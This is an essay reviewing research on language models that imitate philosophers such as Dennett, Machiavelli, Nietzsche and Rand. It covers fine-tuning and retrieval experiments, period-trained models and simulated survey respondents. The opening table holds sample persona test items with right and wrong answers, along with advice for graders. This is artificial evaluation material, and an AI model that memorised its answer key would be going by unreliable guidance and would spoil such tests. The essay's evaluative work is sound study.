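| Rand: May I cheat a customer if nobody will find out? | No. A cheat fakes reality and lives as a parasite on those he fools. | Yes, if it pays. | No. We must put others before ourselves. | Not on her view, but on whether her premises support it |
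| Rand: Should I help an injured stranger? | Yes, if the risk is small, out of good will towards other people and not as a sacrifice. | No. His injury is his problem. | Yes. Everyone has a duty to serve those in need. | Yes, on whether egoism can explain the good will |

In four of the rows, a wrong answer begins with the same word as the right one. Rand and her sanitised double both refuse to cheat the customer and differ only in their reasons. Nietzsche and his caricature both deny that people have equal worth but disagree about what follows from it. A survey that recorded only yes or no would score the double and the caricature as correct, so a tester needs to ask why and then change the case. The tester could tell the Rand persona that the customer is a rich scoundrel, or ask the Nietzsche persona whether Goethe would have enjoyed tormenting his servants. Where scholars disagree, a grader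 should accept any answer that one of them could defend from the texts, and deduct marks only if the persona switches between incompatible readings during a conversation.

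## Models given a thinker's own writings, and whether experts can tell the difference

A model that has learned about Machiavelli more from commentators than from his own books might represent him better if given those books. Developers can do this in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they continue the model's training on the thinker's writings, which shifts its predictions towards that prose. In retrieval, they leave the model unchanged and store the writings in a searchable collection. When a user asks a question, software searches for related passages and adds them to the prompt. Researchers have tried fine-tuning on the writings of a living philosopher, who could say what the right answers were, and retrieval with Machiavelli's.

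### The Dennett experiment

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who wrote mainly about consciousness, free will and evolution, gave Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser all of his philosophical work that existed in digital form. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles, about three million tokens. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023).

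Dennett wrote his answers first, in 40 to 122 words each. The researchers then collected four answers to each question from the model. They discarded answers that were too short, one that discussed Dennett in the third person, and one that might have given offence. They did not select answers for quality, and they trimmed the ones they kept to about the length of Dennett's. For each question, judges saw Dennett's answer mixed with the model's four, guessed which was real, and rated all five from 1 to 5 for likeness to Dennett.

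| Judges | Number | Picked the real answer | Average rating of Dennett's answers | Average rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Most of the ordinary participants had never heard of Dennett, so the researchers asked them which answer came from a real human philosopher. Their score was not clearly better than the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Most of the experts had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett, and the researchers had expected them to get at least 80 percent right.

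The experts' 51 percent should be compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing, since they had to pick Dennett's answer out of five, four of them written by the model. They rated the model's answers low, at an average of 2.34, only a little above the point on the scale labelled "a little like what Dennett might say". However, some of their correct guesses had little to do with philosophy. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, and some judges later explained that they had recognised Dennett's answers because he called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry".

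Fine-tuning taught the model Dennett's phrasing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues searched its answers for strings of words that also appear in his books, partly to check whether it was copying. They found few long matches, mostly stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as". Relative to length, the model's answers contained more five-word matches than Dennett's own answers did, and the researchers suggest that the model may be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favourite turns of phrase than he was. This resembles caricature, but it exaggerates his wording rather than his views.

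### Why passing for Dennett is not the same as agreeing with him

One of the ten questions was whether human beings have free will and which kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett replied that asking the question already showed the answer, because someone who can ask for reasons and weigh them has a freedom they would hate to lose. Eight of the 25 experts picked his answer. Eleven picked a machine answer that the question was huge and complex and that there were different types of freedom, which ended with the example of not being physically constrained.

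Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that this is a standard talking point among compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if physical forces determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so the answer was a reasonable guess, but Thomas Hobbes could have written it in the seventeenth century. It also leaves out which freedoms are worth having, the half of the question on which Dennett had most to say. An expert would have found no mistake in the answer because it makes almost no specific claims. A Nietzsche persona could pass in the same way by saying only that morality has a history.

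Asked whether we could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have none, because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on beliefs. Only five experts chose his answer, while eleven chose a machine-generated answer that some existing robots already have beliefs. Several experts said afterwards that Dennett's answer seemed to conflict with his early work. Dennett later wished he had added a sentence, because he did think that a chess computer is a very limited agent to which we can attribute beliefs about the board. The experts who guessed wrong may therefore have picked the answer with better support in his books, and their choice might not count as an error in a test of how well an answer matched his views.

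The experts gave their lowest rating, 1.20 out of 5, to two answers. One described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe", the sort of mystery Dennett spent much of his career arguing against. The other cast doubt on whether chimpanzees can suffer, compared treating animals well with treating a stone well, and then drew a moral distinction between treating a dog well and treating it badly. The researchers agreed with the experts that neither answer was at all like Dennett.

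Ordinary participants rated the consciousness answer 3.59 for how much it sounded like a real human philosopher. The experts' 1.20 was for how much it sounded like Dennett, so the gap between the two ratings does not measure the value of expertise. A fairer comparison is with the 3.11 that the same participants gave Dennett's real answers on average. To people who didn't know his work, one of the model's worst misrepresentations of him sounded more like a philosopher than his real answers did on average. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warned that students might query such a model instead of reading the author, and take its answers for the author's views.

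The experiment was limited to short answers with no follow-up questions, and the researchers assumed that experts would have detected the model in a real conversation. GPT-3 is also very old, and nobody appears to have used a current model to repeat the test on a philosopher. The version they used had not been post-trained as a cautious assistant, so sanitising can't explain its errors. The same design would be impossible for Machiavelli because he can't supply the real answers, and experts would disagree about him more than the Dennett experts did about Dennett.

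### Machiavelli with his books on file

The most direct test of a Machiavelli persona seems to be a student's thesis, *Artificially Intelligent Political Agents* (Buchner, 2024), in which GPT-4 played Machiavelli, Karl Marx and Winston Churchill in debates about present-day politics. Another copy of the model moderated. The Machiavelli agent could search four files from Project Gutenberg, a free online library: *The Prince*, the *Discourses*, the *History of Florence* and another volume of his works.

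The agent also had a prompt, which reintroduced Machiavelli's reputation. Buchner asked GPT-4 for each figure's main political characteristics and told the agents to show them in their responses. The seven for Machiavelli include "Realpolitik", "Amorality in Governance" and "Separation of Politics from Ethics and Religion". The last is close to Croce's reading, which Berlin wrote his essay to oppose. The list omits republics, liberty and glory, although Buchner's own introduction to Machiavelli mentions his preference for republics in the *Discourses*. The prompt also told the agent that it could break the rules of ethics, and that it should attack its opponents, try to win votes and keep each answer under 70 words, which leaves little room for the conditions Machiavelli attached to his advice.

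In the debate on climate change, the agent proposed making other countries dependent on its green technology and using that as leverage. It also proposed penalising states that failed to protect wildlife, and giving aid only where it brought a strategic advantage. In the debate on recession, it wanted a sovereign wealth fund, a state venture fund for small businesses, public works and an independent central bank. The prompt asked for examples from history, and the files contain many, but in these two debates the agent never mentioned Rome, Florence or any ruler Machiavelli wrote about.

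The agent's output both caricatures and sanitises Machiavelli. Its vocabulary comes from his reputation, with talk of cunning, dominion and "puppeteering the international landscape", but its policies would suit a cautious finance minister. It keeps one thing Machiavelli valued, the survival of the state, but never addresses whether the citizens are free, which he thought distinguished Rome from France.

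At one point the portrayal broke down. The moderator asked Machiavelli whether relying on realpolitik might lead him to neglect renewable energy. The agent playing him attacked realpolitik, declared that a sustainable future "is not a bargaining chip but a necessity" and condemned "transient power plays". In its next turn, it went back to recommending green technology as a means to power. The model may have treated the moderator's question as an opponent's position and followed its instruction to attack opponents. It may also have reverted to its usual Assistant character, but one turn in one transcript isn't enough evidence to tell.

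Five people judged the debates. Buchner chose them for their interest in history and sufficient knowledge of the three politicians, but does not describe them as Machiavelli scholars. They were generally satisfied, and all five listed the moral and ethical viewpoints among the most convincing aspects of the recession debate. Buchner reports no comments about the attack on realpolitik in the climate debate. One reader singled out the proposal for a state venture fund and said, "This passage really resembles my view of Machiavelli." The readers had only their own view of Machiavelli to judge by, because the survey asked for their impressions and did not show them passages from the books to compare with the agent's claims.

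A personality test had the same weakness. Buchner gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire in each role, and the Machiavelli persona came out much less agreeable than the others. This fits Machiavelli's reputation, and Buchner argued that it matched the real man to some extent, but he conceded that no real profile exists to compare it with.

Buchner did not run the debates without the files, so his results can't show whether retrieval helped. It may have helped little on these topics, because a search of *The Prince* for passages on carbon emissions or central banks is unlikely to find anything useful. The model then has to rely on what it already associates with Machiavelli's name. A question about broken promises would be a much better test, since it ought to bring up chapter 18, including Machiavelli's conditions for breaking them.

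### Scenes from an encyclopaedia

Some systems that appear to train a model on a historical person use none of the person's writing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, built separate models of nine figures, among them Socrates, Julius Caesar, Isaac Newton and the *Harry Potter* villain Lord Voldemort. They gave GPT-3.5 each figure's Wikipedia page and used it to generate scenes that probably occurred in that life, complete with dialogue and private thoughts. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on these scenes. The training data for Socrates came to about 1,600 scenes and 896,000 words.

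Socrates left no writings, but Plato's dialogues portray him. This method instead uses a chatbot's elaboration of an encyclopaedia entry, so any caricature in GPT-3.5 would pass into the training text. To deal with one kind of anachronism, Shao and colleagues added "protective" scenes in which someone pesters the character about things it couldn't know, such as computer programming, and the character reacts with confusion. After training on a small number of these scenes, the models professed ignorance of other modern subjects too. This makes a simulated Socrates more believable but doesn't make his arguments more accurate. Other researchers have trained models on survey answers or on the arcs of fictional characters, which don't supply a thinker's arguments either.

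*Beyond Profile* (2025), a study of the Chinese writer Lu Xun (1881–1936), comes closer to testing doctrine. Its scoring instructions include an original passage by Lu Xun and require the judge to mark style and content separately, ignoring one while marking the other. Under this scheme, the vague answer on free will could have scored well for style and poorly for content. But the judge is itself a model, and may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

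### Models trained only on text from before a certain date

Neither fine-tuning nor retrieval removes a model's hindsight. A current model playing Nietzsche has been trained on texts about the Nazis' use of his work, so it may disown them, which he could not have done in 1888. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can remove such knowledge from a model. They compare the model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who can't forget the war that followed. Their alternative is Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on texts up to a cutoff date, which ranges from 1913 to 1946 depending on the model.

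Keeping later knowledge out of a model is hard. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. Old books often carry modern introductions and footnotes, and some of these got through the filters, so Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. The developers used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach it to converse, but they then had a current Claude model judge its replies, which introduced a modern style. After this training, an earlier, smaller version spoke in lists like a chatbot.

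Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions with a model called TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, catalogue notes and web addresses from the training text. When they trained the model to answer questions, they accepted an answer only if its words came from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "thou". However, Claude, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first thousand answers. To check the cut-off, they measured the probability TypewriterLM assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to events after the cut-off, whereas those from Llama 3.1, an ordinary modern model, changed little across the whole period.

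These models have less information about later events, but they don't represent any one person's views. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie a hundred times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. He calls the idea of chatting with Abraham Lincoln "a ruse", because a model has no special access to the inner life of someone whose published words it was trained on. It offers something like the shared assumptions of people whose writing was published. Göttlich and colleagues also pass on the caution that the surviving and digitised archive favours some languages and people over others.

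Ending a model's training text at an early date does little to help it represent these three thinkers' doctrines. Rand published her philosophy after 1930, so a model trained only on text up to that year should have no information about it. English translations of Nietzsche, including *The Will to Power*, appeared before the First World War, decades before Colli and Montinari's edition of the notebooks. The text available to a 1913 model would therefore support treating *The Will to Power* as his main work. For Machiavelli, the cut-offs come about four centuries too late, excluding Berlin and Skinner but keeping Marlowe's Machevill and Shakespeare's "murderous Machiavel". Breen found that Talkie had little command of English from before the eighteenth century, probably because little of its training text is that old.

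In Res Obscura, Breen suggests combining the two remedies by fine-tuning a period model on one author's complete works. His example is the seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher. Breen would use the model to find out which authorities Kircher relied on and what he took for granted, without claiming that it reproduced Kircher's mind. This approach might suit Nietzsche better than Machiavelli. It would still have the weakness of period models, which have less text to learn from. On a set of simple science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43 percent, Talkie 56 and a small modern model 77. Some of that gap comes from questions about later discoveries, but a persona that often gets simple questions wrong is unlikely to follow an argument in the *Genealogy*.

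Experts also find it hard to judge whether a text fits its period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), three expert readers each examined 120 passages completed by models and decided whether someone could plausibly have written them in 1914. They agreed 79 percent of the time, but they called most passages plausible, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They often had to look up facts, and they struggled to judge attitudes, such as how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound. A panel grading a Nietzsche persona on its contempt for ordinary people would have the same difficulty. *Chronologic* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses classifiers trained on authentic period prose to judge style and scores the substance of an answer separately.

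A period model can influence people whether or not it is accurate. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to predict the moral judgements of either the period model Talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral, and afterwards the Talkie group held this belief less strongly than the GPT-5.5 group. The researchers state that such a model is not a historical person and does not establish what people of the time believed.

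### The dispute over using models to interpret philosophers

Philosophers argued about these questions in the comments on a Daily Nous blog post, *AI As History of Philosophy Tool*. The post presented LucretiusGPT, which Kelly Truelove had trained on the writings of Lucretius, the Roman poet who set out Epicurus's philosophy. Truelove asked it how Epicurus would have responded to the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experience they like while they are plugged into it. The answer was that Epicurus would refuse because the machine offers only an illusion of pleasure, not genuine tranquillity.

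The answer is fluent and may be right, but it needed to argue from the texts that calm inside the machine would not count as pleasure. Epicurus thought pleasure was the highest good, and a calm that feels the same inside the machine as outside it looks like pleasure. Without that argument, the answer could simply be attributing a modern reader's dislike of the machine to Epicurus.

Will Roberts, one of the commenters, called the answer "perfect bullshit", meaning that it looked like an answer but was produced without any concern for understanding Lucretius's arguments. In his view, a system that predicts the next word can't give anyone good reason to trust its claims about a text. Kenny Easwaran replied that a good objection is good whoever or whatever produces it, because philosophers evaluate the argument rather than rely on its author's authority. He granted that a model might learn to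 produce arguments that are more convincing than sound.

Easwaran's reply works well for judging whether an argument succeeds, but less well for judging whether Lucretius held a view, because that requires checking his poem, not just reflecting on the argument. The experts who rejected the consciousness answer could do so because they already knew Dennett's books.

Another commenter, P.D., objected to the whole exercise, arguing that scholars seldom write about current controversies in the voice of a dead philosopher. P.D. considered extending a philosopher's view to something he never considered to be original philosophy inspired by him, which people should do for themselves. By that standard, Buchner's debates could not show what Machiavelli thought about central banks, because he had no view on them. Easwaran replied that readers can learn from an argument even if its author has no settled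 view of the world, which defends the debates as a source of ideas but not as accurate representations of the philosophers.

A commenter called mario wanted something more modest, a model given the complete German edition of Kant that could answer questions about the obscure texts he will never get round to reading. Such a model would report what Kant wrote, which someone can check, rather than imitate him. But a reader who hasn't read the book would have trouble noticing when the model leaves out a condition. Retrieval could help if the system showed the passages it had found, with page numbers, next to its answer.

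## Do simulated philosophers disagree as real ones do?

The experts who judged the Dennett model could compare each answer with Dennett's books. Flattening is harder to notice that way, because each persona's answers may look reasonable until someone compares them with the other personas' answers. To detect it, researchers give a model the profiles of hundreds of real philosophers, have it answer survey questions as each one, and compare the simulated philosophers with the real ones. Nobody appears to have done this with scholars of Machiavelli, Nietzsche or Rand, so the results apply to those three only by inference.

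### The PhilPapers Survey

The fullest record of what academic philosophers disagree about is the PhilPapers Survey. In 2020 its editors invited 7,685 philosophers to answer up to 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,785 completed the survey. About 67 percent accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 59 percent favoured compatibilism, Dennett's view of free will. No theory of ethics had a majority. Virtue ethics attracted 37 percent, theories based on duty 32 percent and theories based on consequences 31 percent, and some people chose more than one.

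Multiple-choice answers leave out a philosopher's reasons and often part of the position. In *Editors' thoughts*, their comments on running the survey, Bourget and Chalmers accept a common complaint that the options were often "neither exclusive nor exhaustive". A philosopher who holds a view only under certain conditions has to pick the nearest option or write in another.

The editors also asked people which dead philosophers they would name their own work after. Thirty-nine chose Nietzsche. Rand was an option but wasn't among the 60 most popular choices, and Machiavelli was not on the list.

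### Too little disagreement

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, used the survey to test seven models. They collected the profiles of 277 philosophers who had made some of their answers public. For each one, they told the model that it was a professional philosopher at a particular university, and gave the person's doctorate, specialisms and interests. The prompt contained nothing the philosopher had written. The model chose its answers to the survey questions from the listed options.

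The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B) and a version of Llama that Shi and Haupt had fine-tuned. Shi and Haupt converted each answer to a number, from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", and calculated the variance, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Variance per question averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers, while the models' averages ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude. A real philosopher's answer was typically about a quarter of the scale from the average, compared with about a sixth for a philosopher simulated by GPT-5.1. Claude's answers did not vary on ten questions, including how much philosophical knowledge there is.

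Missing answers weaken this comparison. The real philosophers left 81 percent of the answers blank, so an average question had answers from only about 53 of them. The models also answered for those who had skipped it. If philosophers tend to skip questions on which they have no firm opinion, those who answered would look more divided than the whole group. The sample also overrepresents North Americans, who made up three quarters of it but half of the full survey.

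The simulated philosophers' views also followed their specialisms too closely. One survey question concerns practical reason, or reasoning about what to do. Aristotelians think it aims at a good human life, while Humeans think it serves whatever desires a person has. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour the Aristotelian view. In the simulations the gap averaged 69 points, and all seven models exaggerated it. The gap was only 2 points among the 277 real philosophers, but fewer than five of them specialised in ancient philosophy, so the full survey is the better guide.

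Even where the models reproduced a real pattern, they exaggerated it. In the full survey, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, a far higher share than among other philosophers. GPT-5.1 reproduced this link with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that the specialism fully predicts the answer. Shi and Haupt count this as a match, but no correlation between real philosophers' backgrounds and views exceeded 0.57 in their sample or 0.29 in the full survey.

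### What a single best guess does to a group

Some of this may come from how Shi and Haupt queried the models. They asked for one answer per philosopher and ran the models at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next token every time. Suppose that 60 percent of specialists and 40 percent of other philosophers accept some view. A model that predicts accurately from these figures alone will answer "accept" for every specialist and "reject" for everyone else.

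| | Real group | Likeliest answer for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who accept | 60% | 100% |
| Others who accept | 40% | 0% |
| Gap | 20 points | 100 points |
| Variance within each group | 0.24 | 0 |
| Variance overall | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Correlation between specialism and view | 0.12 | 1 |

The model has made no mistake about philosophy. Its guesses are right for 60 percent of individuals, whereas drawing answers at random in the correct proportions would be right for only 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²). Always giving the majority answer is the best way to guess each person's view, but it misrepresents the group. This strategy also reproduces the main features of Shi and Haupt's results, including the low variance and the exaggerated specialists. If the model does the same on a second question, its answers to the two questions will appear perfectly correlated even if real people's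 answers are almost unrelated.

The lack of detail in the profiles makes this worse. The models' predictions were furthest from the real answers on whether they would choose immortality, to which 45 percent of real philosophers said yes and 41 percent said no. A doctorate and a list of specialisms don't indicate which side a person is on, so a model with more background knowledge would have had much the same trouble.

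But the argument doesn't fully explain the 69-point gap. In the full survey, 39 percent favoured the Aristotelian view of practical reason, 31 percent the Humean and 19 percent the Kantian. Specialists in ancient philosophy are a small minority, so the Aristotelian view must have been the most popular among the others as well. A model that had accurate figures and was given only each philosopher's specialism would have assigned that view to everyone, leaving no gap. Other details in the profiles may have pointed towards Hume or Kant, or the models may have underestimated Aristotle's appeal to people who don't study him.

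The models made a clearer error about personal identity. On the biological view, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. On the psychological view, a person lasts through continuity of memory and character. The psychological view was more than twice as popular in the full survey, and specialists in the philosophy of biology did not differ significantly from other philosophers. Yet four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude, portrayed those specialists as about 43 points more likely to hold the biological view. A best guess from accurate information could not produce this gap. GPT-5.1 and Claude also strongly linked specialists in logic with logicism, the view that mathematics is part of logic, which few philosophers hold.

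In these cases the name of the specialism resembles the name of the view, and Shi and Haupt suspect that the models rely on such associations between words. The adjective "Machiavellian" invites the same mistake. The study did not test this, and a prompt naming Machiavelli gives a model far more information than a list of specialisms does. Still, it is worth checking whether a Machiavelli persona's answers reflect *The Prince* or the associations of the adjective.

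The best-guess problem also affects anyone who uses a model as a panel of experts. A teacher might ask a model to simulate ten Renaissance scholars and have each decide whether Machiavelli's condemnation of Agathocles was sincere. If the model rates sincerity as somewhat more likely, all ten may vote for it, and the students will see a consensus even though real scholars are divided. The teacher would do better to ask the model what proportion of scholars hold each reading and what arguments support each one.

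Shi and Haupt did not test higher temperatures, which might restore some of the variety by making less probable answers more common. However, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often struggle to produce varied creative writing. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested here, which are all now at least a year old. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found more variety in newer models' output than in older models', but still less than in web search results.

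### Which views go together

Philosophers' views come in bundles. People who think everything is physical, for example, are more likely than others to be atheists. Principal component analysis finds such bundles, called components, and measures how much of the variation in people's answers each one accounts for. In Shi and Haupt's sample, the six largest components accounted for 22 percent of the variation among real philosophers and 28 to 34 percent among simulated ones. Shi and Haupt conclude that the models reduce philosophical disagreement to fewer dimensions.

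The full survey casts doubt on that conclusion. Among its respondents, the two largest components account for 12.3 and 8.8 percent of the variation, and four others for at least 2 percent each, for a total of at least 29 percent, which is within the models' range. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the two analyses used different options to represent some questions, but missing answers probably explain much of the difference. If the gaps in the smaller sample fell at random, any two questions would have only about ten respondents in common. Correlations calculated from so few people are mostly noise, which would make the philosophers appear to have many small, unrelated disagreements.

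The content of the components is better evidence of a difference. The largest component for GPT-4o mostly concerned consciousness and the mind, and the largest for Claude combined consciousness with arguments for God. Among real philosophers, the largest component cut across subjects. In the full survey, it seems to connect belief in knowledge that does not come from experience with belief in objective moral truths. The models' components grouped questions more by topic than by the commitments that lead a person from one view to another.

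Shi and Haupt also tried to correct Llama by fine-tuning it on 3,434 survey answers from 226 philosophers. They paired each real answer with its opposite and trained the model to prefer the real one. Afterwards, the correlations between questions were closer to the human pattern, and a measure of mismatch fell from 0.155 to 0.062. But the variance of the answers also fell, from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model gave every philosopher the same answer.

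The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the mismatch measure compares the number of strong and weak correlations, not which questions they connect. On a measure that includes those connections, the model rose only from 0.064 to 0.083, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training that always favors one answer over its opposite teaches a model to pick a side, and at temperature zero even a slight preference makes the answers unanimous. Shi and Haupt mention this as one possible cause of the loss of variety, along with too little training data.

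### Accurate averages

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about simulated philosophers. They used an existing survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science, who had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist," about whether science describes the world as it really is. GPT-3.5 rated the same statements from 0 to 100 in the role of each participant. On average, the model's mean rating of a statement differed from the human mean by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For physicists, GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano gave nearly the same result.

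The physicists' result is more impressive because their prompts described only their field, experience and type of work. The philosophers' prompts stated each person's position in the debate, such as structural realism, so the model only had to work out what that position implied.

The individual ratings, however, were much less alike than these averages. The standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically fall from the average, was 14.7 points larger for real physicists than for simulated ones, and 12.2 points larger for real philosophers. The model's ratings clustered around a central value, while people's ratings spread across the scale or gathered at one end. A judge who saw the individual ratings would notice how few of the simulated physicists took an extreme position. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest that a human judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart,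 which may be true if the judge sees only the averages.

Both studies found a lack of variety, but only one found accurate averages, and the form of the answers may explain the difference. When a model has to give a number, its best single guess is near the group's average. In the worked example, it would rate the view at 60 for each specialist and 40 for everyone else, which keeps the gap at 20 points but removes all the variation within each group. When the model has to choose between "accept" and "reject", the same information leads it to choose "accept" for every specialist and "reject" for everyone else, a gap of 100 points. I think this is the most likely explanation, although nobody has tested it by putting the same questions to the same models in both forms.

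Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found that the simulated participants were more consistent than the real ones. On a coherence scale from 0 to 50, simulated physicists scored 7.7 points higher than real physicists, and simulated philosophers scored 5 points higher than real philosophers. The paper suggests, provocatively, that machines may therefore be better philosophers than humans. But a portrayal should not be more consistent than the person it portrays. Machiavelli, for example, denies Agathocles glory and soon afterwards lists him among those who used cruelty well. A persona that smoothed out this tension would be less faithful to Machiavelli.

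### A Machiavellianism questionnaire

If best guesses were the whole problem, asking a model for percentages should solve it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, did this with 20 collections of survey answers and experimental results. They asked post-trained models what percentage of a group would choose each option. For models without post-training, they took the percentages from the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The score for each of the 45 models compares its error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option an equal share:

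score = 100 × [1 − (model's error ÷ uniform guess's error)]

The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match the real result. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, a prediction of 60 to 40 scores 50, a prediction of 50 to 50 scores 0, and a prediction of 40 to 60 scores −50. The actual calculation divides by the uniform guess's average error across a whole collection. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall, and most models scored below 20.

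Asking for percentages helped less where people disagreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after post-training. On questions where most people gave the same answer, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as opinion became more divided, and post-training made predictions worse on the most divided questions. They attribute this to post-training rewarding a model for finding a single good reply, which narrows the range of answers it predicts. This suggests that the question format is not the only reason models tend towards one answer. That matters for philosophy because so many of its questions divide people. Models also lost more accuracy when the prompt specified how religious a group was than when it specified gender, which fits Shi and Haupt's finding that religious questions were the hardest.

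One of the 20 collections came from the Mach IV, Christie and Geis's Machiavellianism questionnaire. More than 73,000 volunteers had taken it on a website, rating their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. One statement advises people to keep their true motives to themselves unless revealing them is useful. Even the best models often did worse on it than a guess that a fifth of people would choose each point.

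Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make it harder for models to simulate views that go against accepted norms. That would be a form of sanitising, but their results don't establish it. The score doesn't show whether the models predicted answers that were too kind or too cynical. The models did just as badly at predicting how funny people would find a set of jokes, which has less to do with accepted norms. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, well above its overall average of 34.6. The volunteers may also have been unusual, since they chose to take a test of Machiavellianism, while the prompt described them only as users of a website offering personality tests.

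Models can produce cynical answers when asked. In *Behind the Screen* (2024), GPT-4 averaged 53 percent on the Mach IV by default and 79 percent when the researchers told it to play an untrustworthy person. But a model that plays a stereotypical manipulator well could still be bad at predicting how thousands of ordinary people will divide over twenty statements. That is harder because most people will agree with some statements and reject others.

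Neither ability is the same as representing Machiavelli's moral outlook. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), a study of seven models, divides the trait of Machiavellianism into manipulativeness, cynicism, moral disregard and personal gain. Machiavelli preferred republics to princes and denied that Agathocles had won glory, and nothing in that list would lead a persona built from it to make either judgment.

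## Can models reason faithfully from a named moral theory?

Other researchers have tested how models argue for a position, which surveys leave out. They give a model a moral theory and a dilemma, then check how it reasons from the theory to a verdict. They have mostly used theories that are standard in ethics courses, such as those of Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham. None of the tests below asked a model to reason as Machiavelli, Nietzsche or Rand, so the results are indirect evidence of how models represent those three.

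### A stolen loaf under two theories

The example of a dilemma in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) is recognisably the theft in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. A man whose sister's child is starving has no money and no legal way of getting food, so he breaks a bakery window and takes a loaf.

A utilitarian of Bentham's kind compares outcomes and counts everyone's welfare equally. Let p be the chance that the loaf saves the child, L the good of saving her, B the baker's loss, q the chance of arrest, and C the harm that prison would do to the man and his family. He should steal if

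pL > B + qC

Most utilitarians would approve of the theft, because a child's life matters far more than a loaf and a pane of glass. But one loaf lasts a day or two, so p may be small, and C may be large if the whole family lives on the man's wages. A careful utilitarian could therefore tell him not to steal.

Kant instead judges the act by the principle behind it, without adding up benefits. A person may act only on a principle that he could consistently want everyone to follow, which Kant called the categorical imperative. The man's principle might be "when I need something and cannot pay, I take it". If everyone followed it, nobody's possessions would be safe, including the loaf he took. He also uses the baker's property without the baker's consent. He has a duty to help the child, but on the usual reading of Kant that duty does not entitle him to violate the baker's rights, so he may not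 steal. Some Kantians would reply that he acts on a narrower principle, such as taking food only when a life depends on it and repaying it later, which might pass the test.

Suppose a model gives this (invented) Kantian answer: "The categorical imperative commands respect for every rational being. To let the child die would treat her as a mere means. Duty therefore requires the theft, for a life is worth more than a loaf." The answer uses Kant's vocabulary, but failing to feed a child is not using her as a means to anything. The last clause then justifies the theft by weighing a life against a loaf, as a utilitarian like Bentham would.

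Changing the facts is a good way to expose this, because the two arguments respond to different facts.

| Change to the case | Utilitarian argument | Kantian argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ten children are starving, and he can take enough bread for all of them | The case for stealing gets stronger | No change, since the principle is the same |
| Nobody will ever find out | Stronger, since he avoids prison | No change |
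| The baker has told the family to take what they need | Stronger, since he avoids prison | The objection disappears, since the baker has consented |

Researchers sometimes blur theories in similar ways. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which examines whether a model keeps the same ethical stance when a dilemma is reworded, associates utilitarians with "cold reasoning" and suggests that virtue ethics may fit emotional reasoning better. A model could match those descriptions by tone alone. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) gave five models a "rational counselor" persona based on both utilitarianism and Kant. That persona would have no consistent answer about the loaf, though Wu and colleagues tested how well personas help users, not how faithfully they follow a theory.

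### Scores under five theories

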